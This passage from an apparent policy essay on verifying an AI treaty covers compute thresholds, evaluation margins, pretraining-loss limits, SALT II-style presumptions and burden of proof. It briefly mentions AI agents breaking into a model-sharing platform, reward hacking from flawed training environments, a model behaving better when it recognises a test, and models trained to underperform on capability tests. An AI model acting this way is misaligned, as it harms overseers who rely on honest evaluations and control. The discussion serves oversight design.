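Other drafters have chosen very different figures. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals in July 2026 and found that four limit total training compute. Scher and colleagues set the lowest ban, at 10^24 FLOP. Another proposal sets it at 10^25, and two set it at 10^27, with licensing from 10^25. The highest ban is a thousand times the lowest, which reflects how little anyone knows about the scale at which models become dangerous.

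A lower limit gives more protection but is harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites and other methods can find most data centres with the capacity of 10,000 H100 chips if nobody is trying to hide them. A 100-chip facility fits in a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive external features. At full theoretical speed, 10,000 H100s would complete a 10^24 run in 28 hours, while 100 would need about four months. Real runs are slower, but a patient state could break a 10^24 ban with equipment that inspectors would struggle to find.

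### How a compute margin wears away

Iraq's 150-kilometre limit was as strict in 2003 as it had been in 1991, because kilometres don't change. A compute limit becomes looser every year, as developers learn to get the same capability from fewer operations. If the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of *g* each year, then:

- years until the margin is gone = log(margin) / log(*g*)

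Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and the treaty bans runs above 10^24. The margin is a factor of 100. If *g* is six, the margin lasts about 2.6 years, after which a developer could reach the capability with a lawful run.

The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). They combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then compared models of different sizes within families that a developer had trained in the same way, to estimate how much extra compute improves capability when the algorithms stay the same. Frontier models had improved faster than their growing compute could explain, and Ho and colleagues attributed the rest of the improvement to better algorithms and data.

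Only three model families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA. The estimated yearly gain ranges from none to a factor of 50, depending on the family.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Life of a hundredfold margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | An older estimate that Scher and Thiergart use | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.6 years |
| 20 times | Ho and colleagues, from LLaMA 3.1 alone | 1.5 years |
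| 50 times | Ho and colleagues, top of the range | 1.2 years |

Cheaper chips would let more states and companies afford to break the rule, though they don't affect the margin. Scher and Thiergart put the yearly improvement in operations per dollar at about 1.3 times. Together with a sixfold gain in efficiency, this would cut the cost of training a given capability almost eightfold each year.

Algorithms may improve more slowly at the scales where a treaty would still allow training. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many new algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. If so, a figure based on frontier models overstates how fast a 10^24 limit loses its effect. The draft by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better algorithms, partly to preserve its compute limits.

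The margin may also erode faster. AP (2026), citing an independent monitoring group, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast in November 2026 as a year earlier. Averages can also hide sudden leaps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. Another invention of that size would shrink a safety margin from a factor of 100 to about 14.

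Some proposed limits may already be too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. The two proposals that ban training only above 10^27 would have allowed all of these models, but would have required licences for any that used more than 10^25.

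backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure very bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring compute. A reply there by Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest ones could have used more. Nesov added that what matters is how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. This is a fair correction, but it doesn't restore confidence in a limit of 10^26 or above.

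Anthropic no longer regards 10^26 as enough. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that this threshold could miss some capable models and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In that incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had supported 10^26 as a starting point for California's frontier AI law, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. At a sixfold yearly gain, this tenfold reduction offsets about 15 months of progress.

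### Harmless models that the margin bars

With a trigger level of 3.3%, the inspectorate will bar some models that could never reach 10%, partly because the samples are small. A model that succeeds at 1% of attempts, however hard anyone tries, has a 75% chance of failing 29 times in a row, which is all that a test without a margin requires. It has only a 41% chance of failing 89 times in a row, which the 3.3% trigger level requires.

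The inspectorate can make the 1% model much less likely to fail by running a larger test. In 600 attempts, it could allow up to 12 successes and still be 95% confident that the rate was below 3.3%, and the 1% model would pass about 99% of the time. At $10 an attempt, the test would cost $6,000. It would also use up the entire sealed pool of tasks, which would be a greater loss than the money.

A model that succeeds 5% of the time in the test and would reach 7.5% under the best elicitation is lawful, but the margin bars it, and running more attempts would not change that. How often this happens depends on how quickly models pass through the range between 3.3% and 10%. If each new generation tripled the success rate, the margin would bring restrictions forward by one generation, or three to six months at the recent pace of releases. That seems acceptable when the banned capability could kill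 many people. The drawback is greater for a capability that improves slowly, because lawful models might then stay in that range for years.

Compute limits are blunter. Training gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, yet when OpenAI tried to make the model dangerous, the model did not reach the company's "High" level in biology or hacking. The draft agreement would let people keep using that model but would ban training another like it. It includes possible exemptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

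A false bar also does less damage if crossing the trigger level has milder consequences than crossing the banned threshold. Scher and colleagues, for example, use their 10^22 limit to require approval and monitoring rather than to ban. If a test of M failed to rule out 3.3%, the result could lead to limits on M's use and a second test by another team.

### Fixed, scheduled and adjustable limits

Wherever the drafters put the limit, tests have to work on both sides of it. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* uses a simulation to show why. It places danger on a scale from 0 to 10, and tests have a certain detection rate at each level. For a model that has reached the top of the scale, the formula is:

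- chance of never noticing that it crossed the limit = exp(−total detection rate between the limit and the top)

In the weaker of two scenarios, tests are moderately sensitive up to level 6 and almost useless beyond it. With the limit at 5, testers miss the crossing about 40% of the time. With the limit above level 6, they miss it more than 80% of the time. By the same formula, lowering the limit to 4 would reduce the miss rate to about 25%, because testers would have more levels at which to detect the crossing. The numbers are illustrative, and the simulation assumes that tests never give false alarms, so it shows the benefit of a lower limit but not the drawbacks.

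It also shows two ways a treaty body could fall behind. Tests understate how dangerous models are, and this bias grows quickly once models move beyond the range the tests cover well. Tests also detect crossings late. If testing is equally sensitive across the whole scale, weak tests detect a crossing after an average of 1.5 units of progress, while tests with four times the detection rate take 0.5.

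A fixed limit is the simplest to write and the hardest to manipulate. It works well for a quantity like missile range, or a success rate on tasks that stay the same. It is a poor fit for training compute because the margin could disappear while a party that was content with the limit when it signed blocked any change.

A scheduled limit falls automatically, for example by a factor of six each year. Nobody has to agree that the danger has grown, and delays in testing don't matter. But the limit will be wrong if the forecast of efficiency gains is wrong. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the limit will be eight times stricter than intended after three years. If it improves twentyfold, the limit will be 37 times too loose. On the sixfold schedule, a ban that starts at 10^24 would reach 10^22 after 2.6 years. By then 16 chips could exceed it in little more than a week, and inspectors would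 have to monitor clusters so small that they currently have little hope of finding them.

Scher and colleagues would have a committee evaluate models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so that it could respond if rising scores showed that algorithms had improved despite the restrictions on research. In an emergency, the head of their proposed technical body could change the limits immediately, but only for 30 days. To last longer, the change would need approval from a council initially made up of the United States and China, each with a veto. Either country could therefore undo a tighter limit by withholding approval.

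The drafters could reverse that default, so that the limit would fall on schedule unless the committee agreed that the evidence justified slowing or stopping it. A deadlock would then keep some harmless models off the market instead of letting the margin run out, and anyone who wanted a looser limit would have a reason to fund better measurements. The committee should still be able to tighten the limit for 30 days without a vote, because a schedule based on average progress would not account for an invention as important as the transformer.

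## Presuming a capability from facts that can be checked

Inspectors can establish some facts about M more reliably than its capabilities. They can work out roughly how much compute State A used to train it, or whether State A built it from a model that is already restricted. A treaty can presume from such a fact that M has the banned capability, even if nobody has seen it succeed at a single task.

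### How a presumption works

Suppose the treaty presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has the banned capability, and State A trained model M with 2 × 10^25. Inspectors confirm that M is over the threshold by comparing State A's training records with its chips and electricity use. M then counts as capable, and State A might be allowed to run it only at inspected sites. If the presumption is rebuttable, the treaty must also specify what evidence would overturn it.

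Ordinary law has both rebuttable and conclusive presumptions. Many legal systems presume that a person missing for seven years is dead, but evidence that the person is alive rebuts the presumption. English law conclusively presumes that a child under ten cannot commit a crime, regardless of any evidence about the particular child. A conclusive presumption of capability would work like a ban on the fact that triggers it.

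Whether to allow a rebuttal depends on how accurate the tests are. If, for example, 100 models exceed the trigger and 30 of them have the banned capability, a conclusive presumption restricts all 100, including the 70 that lack the capability. Suppose states can instead rebut the presumption by showing that a model passes a test, and the test detects the capability in 80% of the models that have it and passes 90% of those that don't. Then only seven models are wrongly restricted, but six that have the capability are cleared. A test that detected the capability less often would clear more of them.

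### The SALT II counting rule

SALT II, the arms treaty the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, used a conclusive presumption. The treaty limited how many launchers each side could have for missiles with MIRVs, multiple warheads that can each strike a separate target. Satellites could photograph a silo, and radar and listening posts could track a test flight, but none of these could show how many warheads a missile in its silo carried.

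The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* therefore counted launchers by type, defining launchers of MIRVed missiles as launchers "of the types developed and tested" for them. Under its agreed statements and common understandings, which Law Insider reproduces, if one launcher contained or launched a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type was considered developed and tested for MIRVed missiles. All of these launchers counted towards the limit, except test and training launchers.

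The rule deliberately overcounted MIRV launchers. The Soviet Union had fitted some missiles of its MIRVed types with one large warhead, but their launchers still counted as MIRV launchers. Near Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in Ukraine, it had silos for single-warhead missiles beside similar-looking silos for MIRVed ones, and the treaty counted both kinds as MIRV launchers.

The two sides were still disputing MIRV verification in 1975, according to a negotiating history published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). They probably accepted overcounting in the end for three reasons. A more accurate count would have required inspectors at missile silos, which the Soviet Union would not allow at the time. Either side could also have replaced a single warhead with MIRVs without any visible sign, so any missile of a type tested with MIRVs was potentially MIRVed, whatever it carried that day.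 And each side could keep a new missile out of the count by never testing it with MIRVs.

Overcounting also did not force either side to scrap anything to meet the treaty's limit of 1,200 launchers for MIRVed missiles on land and at sea. According to the agreed data that FAS reproduces, the United States had 1,046 of these launchers in November 1978, and the Soviet Union had 704. Neither country ratified SALT II, but both honoured its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

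Later treaties made the count more precise, and the parties needed the presumption less as inspection improved. START I, signed in 1991, assigned a number of warheads to each existing type of missile. It counted a new type as carrying the largest number of warheads its owner had flight-tested on it, according to the text published by Equipo Nizkor. By then inspectors could also look under the nose cones of a sample of missiles. New START, signed in 2010, counted the warheads actually on deployed missiles.

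An AI treaty can presume a capability from a checkable fact, as SALT II did, but training compute is weaker evidence than SALT II's flight tests. A flight test with MIRVs showed that the missile type could carry them, whereas heavy training compute doesn't show that a model can do any particular thing. A closer parallel would be a rule that once one version of a model has shown the banned capability, every version built from the same weights counts as having it.

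### The EU's presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act has a rebuttable presumption based on training compute. The Act puts a general-purpose model in a stricter class, "systemic risk", if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models (European Commission, *Article 51*). It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities. The provider of a model in this class must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

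One advantage of compute is its timing, since developers have to allocate it before training starts. The EU AI Act relies on this in *Recital 112*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, under which providers should notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it.

A provider can argue in its notification that the model's specific characteristics mean it does not present systemic risks. Under the Commission's guidelines, showing that safeguards reduce the risk is not enough, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. The provider must supply the evidence, and the Commission has wide discretion in judging whether a model matches the most advanced ones. The Commission must reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated (myctrl.tools, *Article 52.3*). If the Commission itself designated the model, the provider can ask for a reassessment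 after six months, but must give reasons that are "objective, detailed and new" (European Commission, *Article 52*).

The Commission does not appear to have published a decision on any rebuttal, so providers have no precedent for how much evidence is enough.

Treaty drafters should copy the EU's refusal to count safeguards, since a state that owns a model can remove them. The comparison with "the most advanced models" would suit a treaty less well, because a model could drop out of the EU's class as the frontier advances while remaining just as dangerous. The 10% threshold in State A's treaty doesn't shift with the frontier.

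### When developers could not rule a capability out

Several AI companies have applied a kind of presumption of capability to their own models when test results came uncomfortably close to a danger level.

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. ASL-3 was meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 could give such help, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out. In one trial of planning how to acquire a biological weapon, people with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic added filters that block dangerous biological answers and made the model's weights harder to steal. It released a weaker model,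 Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day without these measures because tests of that model did rule the danger out.

OpenAI did something similar on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer. The company treated it as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI trained the system to refuse dangerous requests and monitored its conversations. In August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for weapons assistance, and the company added safeguards while it continued its assessment.

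These precautions were modest compared with a treaty's. All three products went on sale, and each company decided for itself how much doubt called for precautions. A company can accept a low trigger if the consequence is a filter on some answers, but State A would fight much harder over a trigger that took M off the market.

By late 2026 the companies were relying less on individual test results. That November, Anthropic relied on a forecast about future models when it declared that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research. Outsiders can't easily check such judgements. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses a report Anthropic issued in February 2026, notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of faster research. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on a model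 released that February, agreed that ASL-3 was the right level for the model but thought Anthropic's process for deciding was breaking down.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Treaty inspectors would need the same access to check a company's reasons for presuming a capability or lifting the presumption.

### OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining loss

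In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers base shared limits partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The loss is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Loss can also be expressed as perplexity. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.76 is a perplexity of about 2.1, roughly the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

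Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of what AI systems can do comes from this one process of prediction and that later methods mainly make use of it. If so, loss could indicate abilities nobody has thought to test. It is also a single number, doesn't have a ceiling as benchmarks do, and is available before the next stage, reinforcement learning, begins.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Developers would agree not to cross a given limit until they reached a milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

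A limit of this kind might leave little time to prepare. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. At the recent pace, the company would reach a loss of 0.70 in about two and a half months.

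In December, Kaplan replied for Anthropic with the company's loss figures and three objections. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but considers loss alone a poor basis for a limit.

Reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, can add a great deal of capability without changing the pretraining loss. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the reply, gives Kaplan's figures. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

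| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

**Developers could raise the measured loss on purpose.** A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let its data drift away from the format of the test text. Each could raise the loss without weakening the finished model. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company loses almost nothing by reporting a higher one. Kaplan argues that to lower a composite capability score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it, and auditors could catch the lie.

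**A limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning.** They could start with a smaller pretrained model and train it much harder with reinforcement learning, or move some next-token prediction into that stage, where the limit wouldn't count it. Kaplan thinks this would be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks it trains its models on, and heavy training can amplify any flaw in how an environment awards points. Flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026).

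Kaplan also compared four Claude models that had gone through the same later training. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 on an automated audit in which lower scores mean less misbehaviour, and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Kaplan acknowledges that this is weak evidence, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise a test and may have behaved better for that reason.

A risk on the other side is that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan concedes this but expects the AI systems that monitor them to improve as well, and judges that limiting pretraining alone would be worse.

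Kaplan's objections are strongest against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki's proposal, as quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), refers to "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan's alternative also keeps loss as an early warning. It adds a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

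The first objection matters less for a presumption than for a limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. A presumption needs only the lower bound, since a treaty could presume that a model with very low loss is capable without treating high loss as evidence of safety. GPT-4.5 is also a weaker counterexample under a treaty, because its low loss may point to capability that more reinforcement learning would have drawn out.

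The second objection is more serious, and Kaplan's remedy would not work well against a state. A company that makes its model look weak may lose customers, but State A might use M only in secret and have no customers. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman also called loss easy to manipulate. Davidmanheim thought it harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agreed that a developer could easily sabotage the result on a known text.

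Inspectors would also need to measure loss in a common unit. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have similar capability scores, but their losses are 0.237 and 0.761 because each company used its own data and its own way of dividing text into tokens. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 1,200 on the same passage. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.75. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead gives both models the same result. The inspectorate would have to run the measurement itself, on text that State A had never seen.

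### Choosing a trigger fact

| Trigger fact | When inspectors can know it | What it misses | How State A could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Better algorithms | Split or disguise a training run |
| Pretraining loss | After pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Worsen the figure on purpose |
| Composite capability score | After all training | Whatever the tests fail to elicit | Train the model to underperform |
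| Descent from a restricted model | When State A starts modifying the restricted weights | Models trained from scratch | Hide the copying, or train a new model on the old one's outputs |

Training compute is the best first trigger because inspectors can check it earliest and without running the model, although the drafters would have to lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve.

A composite score comes closest to measuring what the treaty is meant to control, but it comes from tests and shares their weakness. For Kaplan's comparison, Anthropic tested its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at their public settings, so even those scores reflect different levels of elicitation. The scores are also uncertain: Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro about 154, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. If the trigger were 155, State A and its rival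 could use that range to make opposite claims about whether such a model had reached it.

The points on such a scale may also differ in size. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has steps that always represent the same improvement. For a study of AI prices, *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) removed benchmarks whose answers might have leaked into training data. The ranking of models hardly changed, but the spacing between them changed enough to substantially alter the estimated yearly fall in prices. Drafters who use a composite score should therefore name a reference model and ask whether M ranks above it, because the answer depends only on the order of the models.

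Descent from an earlier model is the strongest trigger for the presumption when it applies, because the parent model has already shown the capability or could not be cleared of it. Inspectors can compare the two models' weights directly, and State A would have to change the weights a great deal to hide a close relationship. Training a new model on the old one's outputs leaves no such trace, so inspectors would need State A's data records to detect it.

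Combining triggers reduces the errors of each, but the treaty must specify how many of them a model must meet. Suppose each of three triggers misses 30% of dangerous models and wrongly catches 20% of harmless ones, and that these errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models caught |
|---|---|---|
| Any one trigger is enough | 2.7% | 48.8% |
| Two of three | 21.6% | 10.4% |

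Real triggers would overlap more than this, because big training runs usually also produce low loss and high scores. Combining triggers would therefore help less.

### Harmless models, near misses and weak rebuttals

A low compute trigger would catch many harmless models, including large ones that only forecast the weather. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, face a similar choice about which uses of compute should count towards a limit on AI progress. They would rather include harmless work than leave out work that matters, and they want definitions that still apply when a company relabels its work. The simplest option would be to count everything a company does. They allow exceptions for some safety and product work, but would drop these if they proved too hard to judge.

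A treaty could likewise have a short list of exemptions, each tied to something inspectors can verify. It might exempt a weather model whose training data contain no text or computer code, but it would not exempt a model just because a state describes it as scientific. The SALT II negotiators also made overcounting tolerable by setting the limits above what each side already had. An AI treaty could let each state run a quota of presumed-capable models at inspected sites. A state could then still use a model that was wrongly presumed capable, though less conveniently.

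State A could also train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the trigger, and later add 4 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total of 1.3 × 10^25 would exceed the trigger, so the rule should count all the compute that goes into a model over its lifetime. It should include compute spent on generating training data with another model, because State A could otherwise shift much of its compute to that step. The inspectorate could also test a random quarter of the models that fall between a tenth of the trigger and the trigger itself. If State A trained three such models, there would be a 42% chance that none would be tested.

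State A could still use its compute more efficiently. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's warning that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train models. To cover this, the rule could presume that any model ranking above a restricted one has the capability, however little compute it used.

The hardest problem is a rebuttal that relies on the same weak tests. The drafters adopted the presumption because 60 failed attempts could not show that M was safe. If State A can rebut it with another 60 failed attempts, the presumption only causes delay.

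A trigger fact should also change how inspectors read a null result, because it raises the prior probability that M is capable. If that prior is 60%, and the procedure finds the capability nine times in ten when M has it, a null result still leaves a 13% chance that M is capable. To reduce that chance to 5%, the procedure would have to find the capability about 96.5% of the time. Such a high detection rate may become harder to achieve, at least in some fields. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), by METR staff, reports that the skills relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

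The treaty should therefore require some evidence of a different kind. State A might show that it removed hazardous biology from M's training data. Bengio and colleagues describe such filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to strip out of a model after its release. Inspectors would have to examine the data directly, and the argument would fail if M could find the missing knowledge online or learn it from further training.

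State A could also compare M with an older public model that outperforms M on every relevant benchmark and that many skilled people have tried for years, without success, to turn to the banned use. The comparison would be informative because those people used different methods and had no connection to State A. But it would reveal little about M if State A had trained M to hide its capabilities, so the inspectorate would have to run the benchmarks itself and retrain M to undo any deliberate underperformance. The standard of proof determines how strong the whole case must be.

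## Making the declaring state prove its case

State A maintains that M lacks the banned capability, and its rival replies that 60 failed attempts don't prove it. To settle such disputes, a rule that the declaring state must prove its model safe would also have to specify what the state must hand over, how convincing its evidence must be, and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

### Two burdens and a standard

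*Evidentiary Issues* (Benzing, 2019), a chapter on procedure at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), separates two duties that "burden of proof" can mean. The burden of production is a duty to put evidence forward. Under the burden of persuasion, if a court can't establish a disputed fact, it treats the fact as non-existent and decides the issue against the party that had to prove it. A treaty can split the two, for instance by obliging State A to hand over its training records while leaving the inspectorate to prove that M is capable. The treaty must also set a standard of proof for whichever party has to persuade.

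Suppose M's training compute puts the prior probability that it is capable at 60%, and the inspectorate's null result reduces this to 13%. What happens to M still depends on the rule:

| Who must prove what | Standard | Result for M |
|---|---|---|
| The inspectorate, that M has the capability | More than 50% | Cleared |
| The inspectorate, that M has the capability | At least 95% | Cleared |
| State A, that M lacks the capability | More than 50% | Cleared |
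| State A, that M lacks the capability | At least 95% | Restricted |

If the standard of proof is *s*, the outcome depends on which side bears the burden of persuasion whenever the probability that a model has the capability lies between 1 − *s* and *s*. At a standard of 50%, the burden matters only in an exact tie, but at 95% it matters for any probability between 5% and 95%, which would probably include most of the models that states argue about.

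The right standard depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a false clearance does harm *C* and a false bar does harm *B*, restricting M does less expected harm than clearing it whenever the probability that M is capable exceeds *B*/(*B* + *C*). Parties that consider a false clearance 19 times as bad as a false bar should therefore restrict M whenever that probability exceeds 5%, which means State A must show that M is at least 95% likely to lack the capability.

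No test can supply that ratio. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives a precedent from 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each number reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not a seismological finding. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests.

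### The usual rule in international law

If a treaty does not assign the burden of persuasion, the accuser normally bears it. The ICJ applied this rule when Argentina sued Uruguay over pulp mills on a river the two countries share. Argentina had argued that the precautionary approach in their 1975 treaty on the river reversed the burden of proof, and also that the treaty placed the burden equally on both sides.

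In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the ICJ rejected both arguments. It held that a party asserting a fact must prove it, whether applicant or respondent. A precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting the treaty, but it did not reverse the burden of proof. The Court added that a respondent should still co-operate by providing evidence it has.

An AI treaty that only urged caution would therefore probably leave State A's rival to prove that M was dangerous, which it could hardly do without access to M. Drafters who want a different result should write it into the treaty, and they can do so by making State A rely on an exception to a prohibition. Benzing explains that a party relying on an exception normally has to prove the facts behind it. When the United States claimed self-defence in a case about its attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the ICJ required it to show that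 Iran had attacked first.

If the rule is "No state may run a model that has the banned capability," the accuser must prove that M has the capability. If the rule is "No state may run a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP unless it shows that the model lacks the banned capability," State A must prove that M falls under the exception, as with a rebuttable presumption.

International courts have no single standard of proof. Prima facie evidence is at the lower end, and *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* describes it as conclusive unless the other party rebuts it. At the upper end, the ICJ requires a high level of certainty for an accusation as grave as genocide. *Separate Opinion of Judge Greenwood* (2010) argued that the balance of probabilities was enough in the pulp mills case, partly because a higher standard would make it "all but impossible" for a state to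 meet its burden of proof in environmental disputes. That concern applies even more to a state that has to prove a negative.

Argentina failed to prove that the mills had polluted the river unlawfully, but it won on procedure. Uruguay was required to inform a joint river commission of its plans but issued environmental permits first. The judges could establish this largely by comparing dates, without resolving the scientific dispute. An inspectorate would likewise find it much easier to show that State A had withheld a record than to show that M had a capability.

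### Iraq's missing weapons

The UN Security Council reversed the burden of proof for Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Resolution 687 gave Iraq 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons and required it to give them up for destruction under international supervision. Iraq declared only some of them. In the summer of 1991, it secretly destroyed much of the rest and kept few records, so it had little evidence to offer when inspectors later asked what had happened to those weapons.

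In November 2002, the UN Security Council demanded a full and accurate declaration from Iraq in Resolution 1441, and Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, told the Council in January 2003 that the declaration left old questions unanswered. According to an Iraqi air force document, Iraq had dropped about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had claimed. The unaccounted-for bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. In February, Blix warned the Council not to conclude that the missing weapons existed, but said that they might.

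The United States cited such gaps as evidence that Iraq was still armed, and invaded in March 2003. Its Iraq Survey Group searched the country and reported in 2004 that there were no stockpiles. The group found a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, which meant that Iraq had failed to account for weapons it no longer had.

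State A could end up in the same position if the treaty required records that nobody had told it to keep. Drafters should list the required records before training begins. A gap in them may justify restricting M, but it doesn't show that M has the capability.

### Syria's declaration

Syria also had to declare everything. By May 2026 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared and of the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). But the OPCW still could not consider the declaration accurate and complete. Of the 26 issues it had reported since 2014, 19 remained open. According to the OPCW (2024), the issues involved weapons that Syria might never have declared and declared weapons whose fate inspectors could not verify.

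In 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to complete its declaration and resolve the open issues. Syria did neither, and in 2021 the member states suspended some of its rights in the organisation. The government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's in December 2024 inherited the same duties but did not necessarily know where everything was. It opened an investigation after 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the OPCW drew up a list of the equipment and expertise Syria would need to meet its obligations.

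The OPCW then relaxed its original condition that Syria complete every measure before regaining its rights. In November 2025 the member states authorised the Council to take account of any progress, and on 9 July 2026 the Council adopted a decision to restore the rights, according to the Qatar Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026). Less than two months earlier, the OPCW had reported that Syria had completed none of the required measures. In effect, Syria regained its rights by co-operating, before it had proved its declaration complete.

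More evidence has followed. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs its inspectors had found in May, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026) reported that Syria had handed over around 100,000 documents by mid-October. In early November inspectors identified what they believe is equipment for making or using chemical weapons. The OPCW's director-general said on 24 November that the aim was still to normalise the Syrian case, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

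### How the atomic agency words its conclusions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It asks each state to keep accounts of its material, and inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements:

- material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

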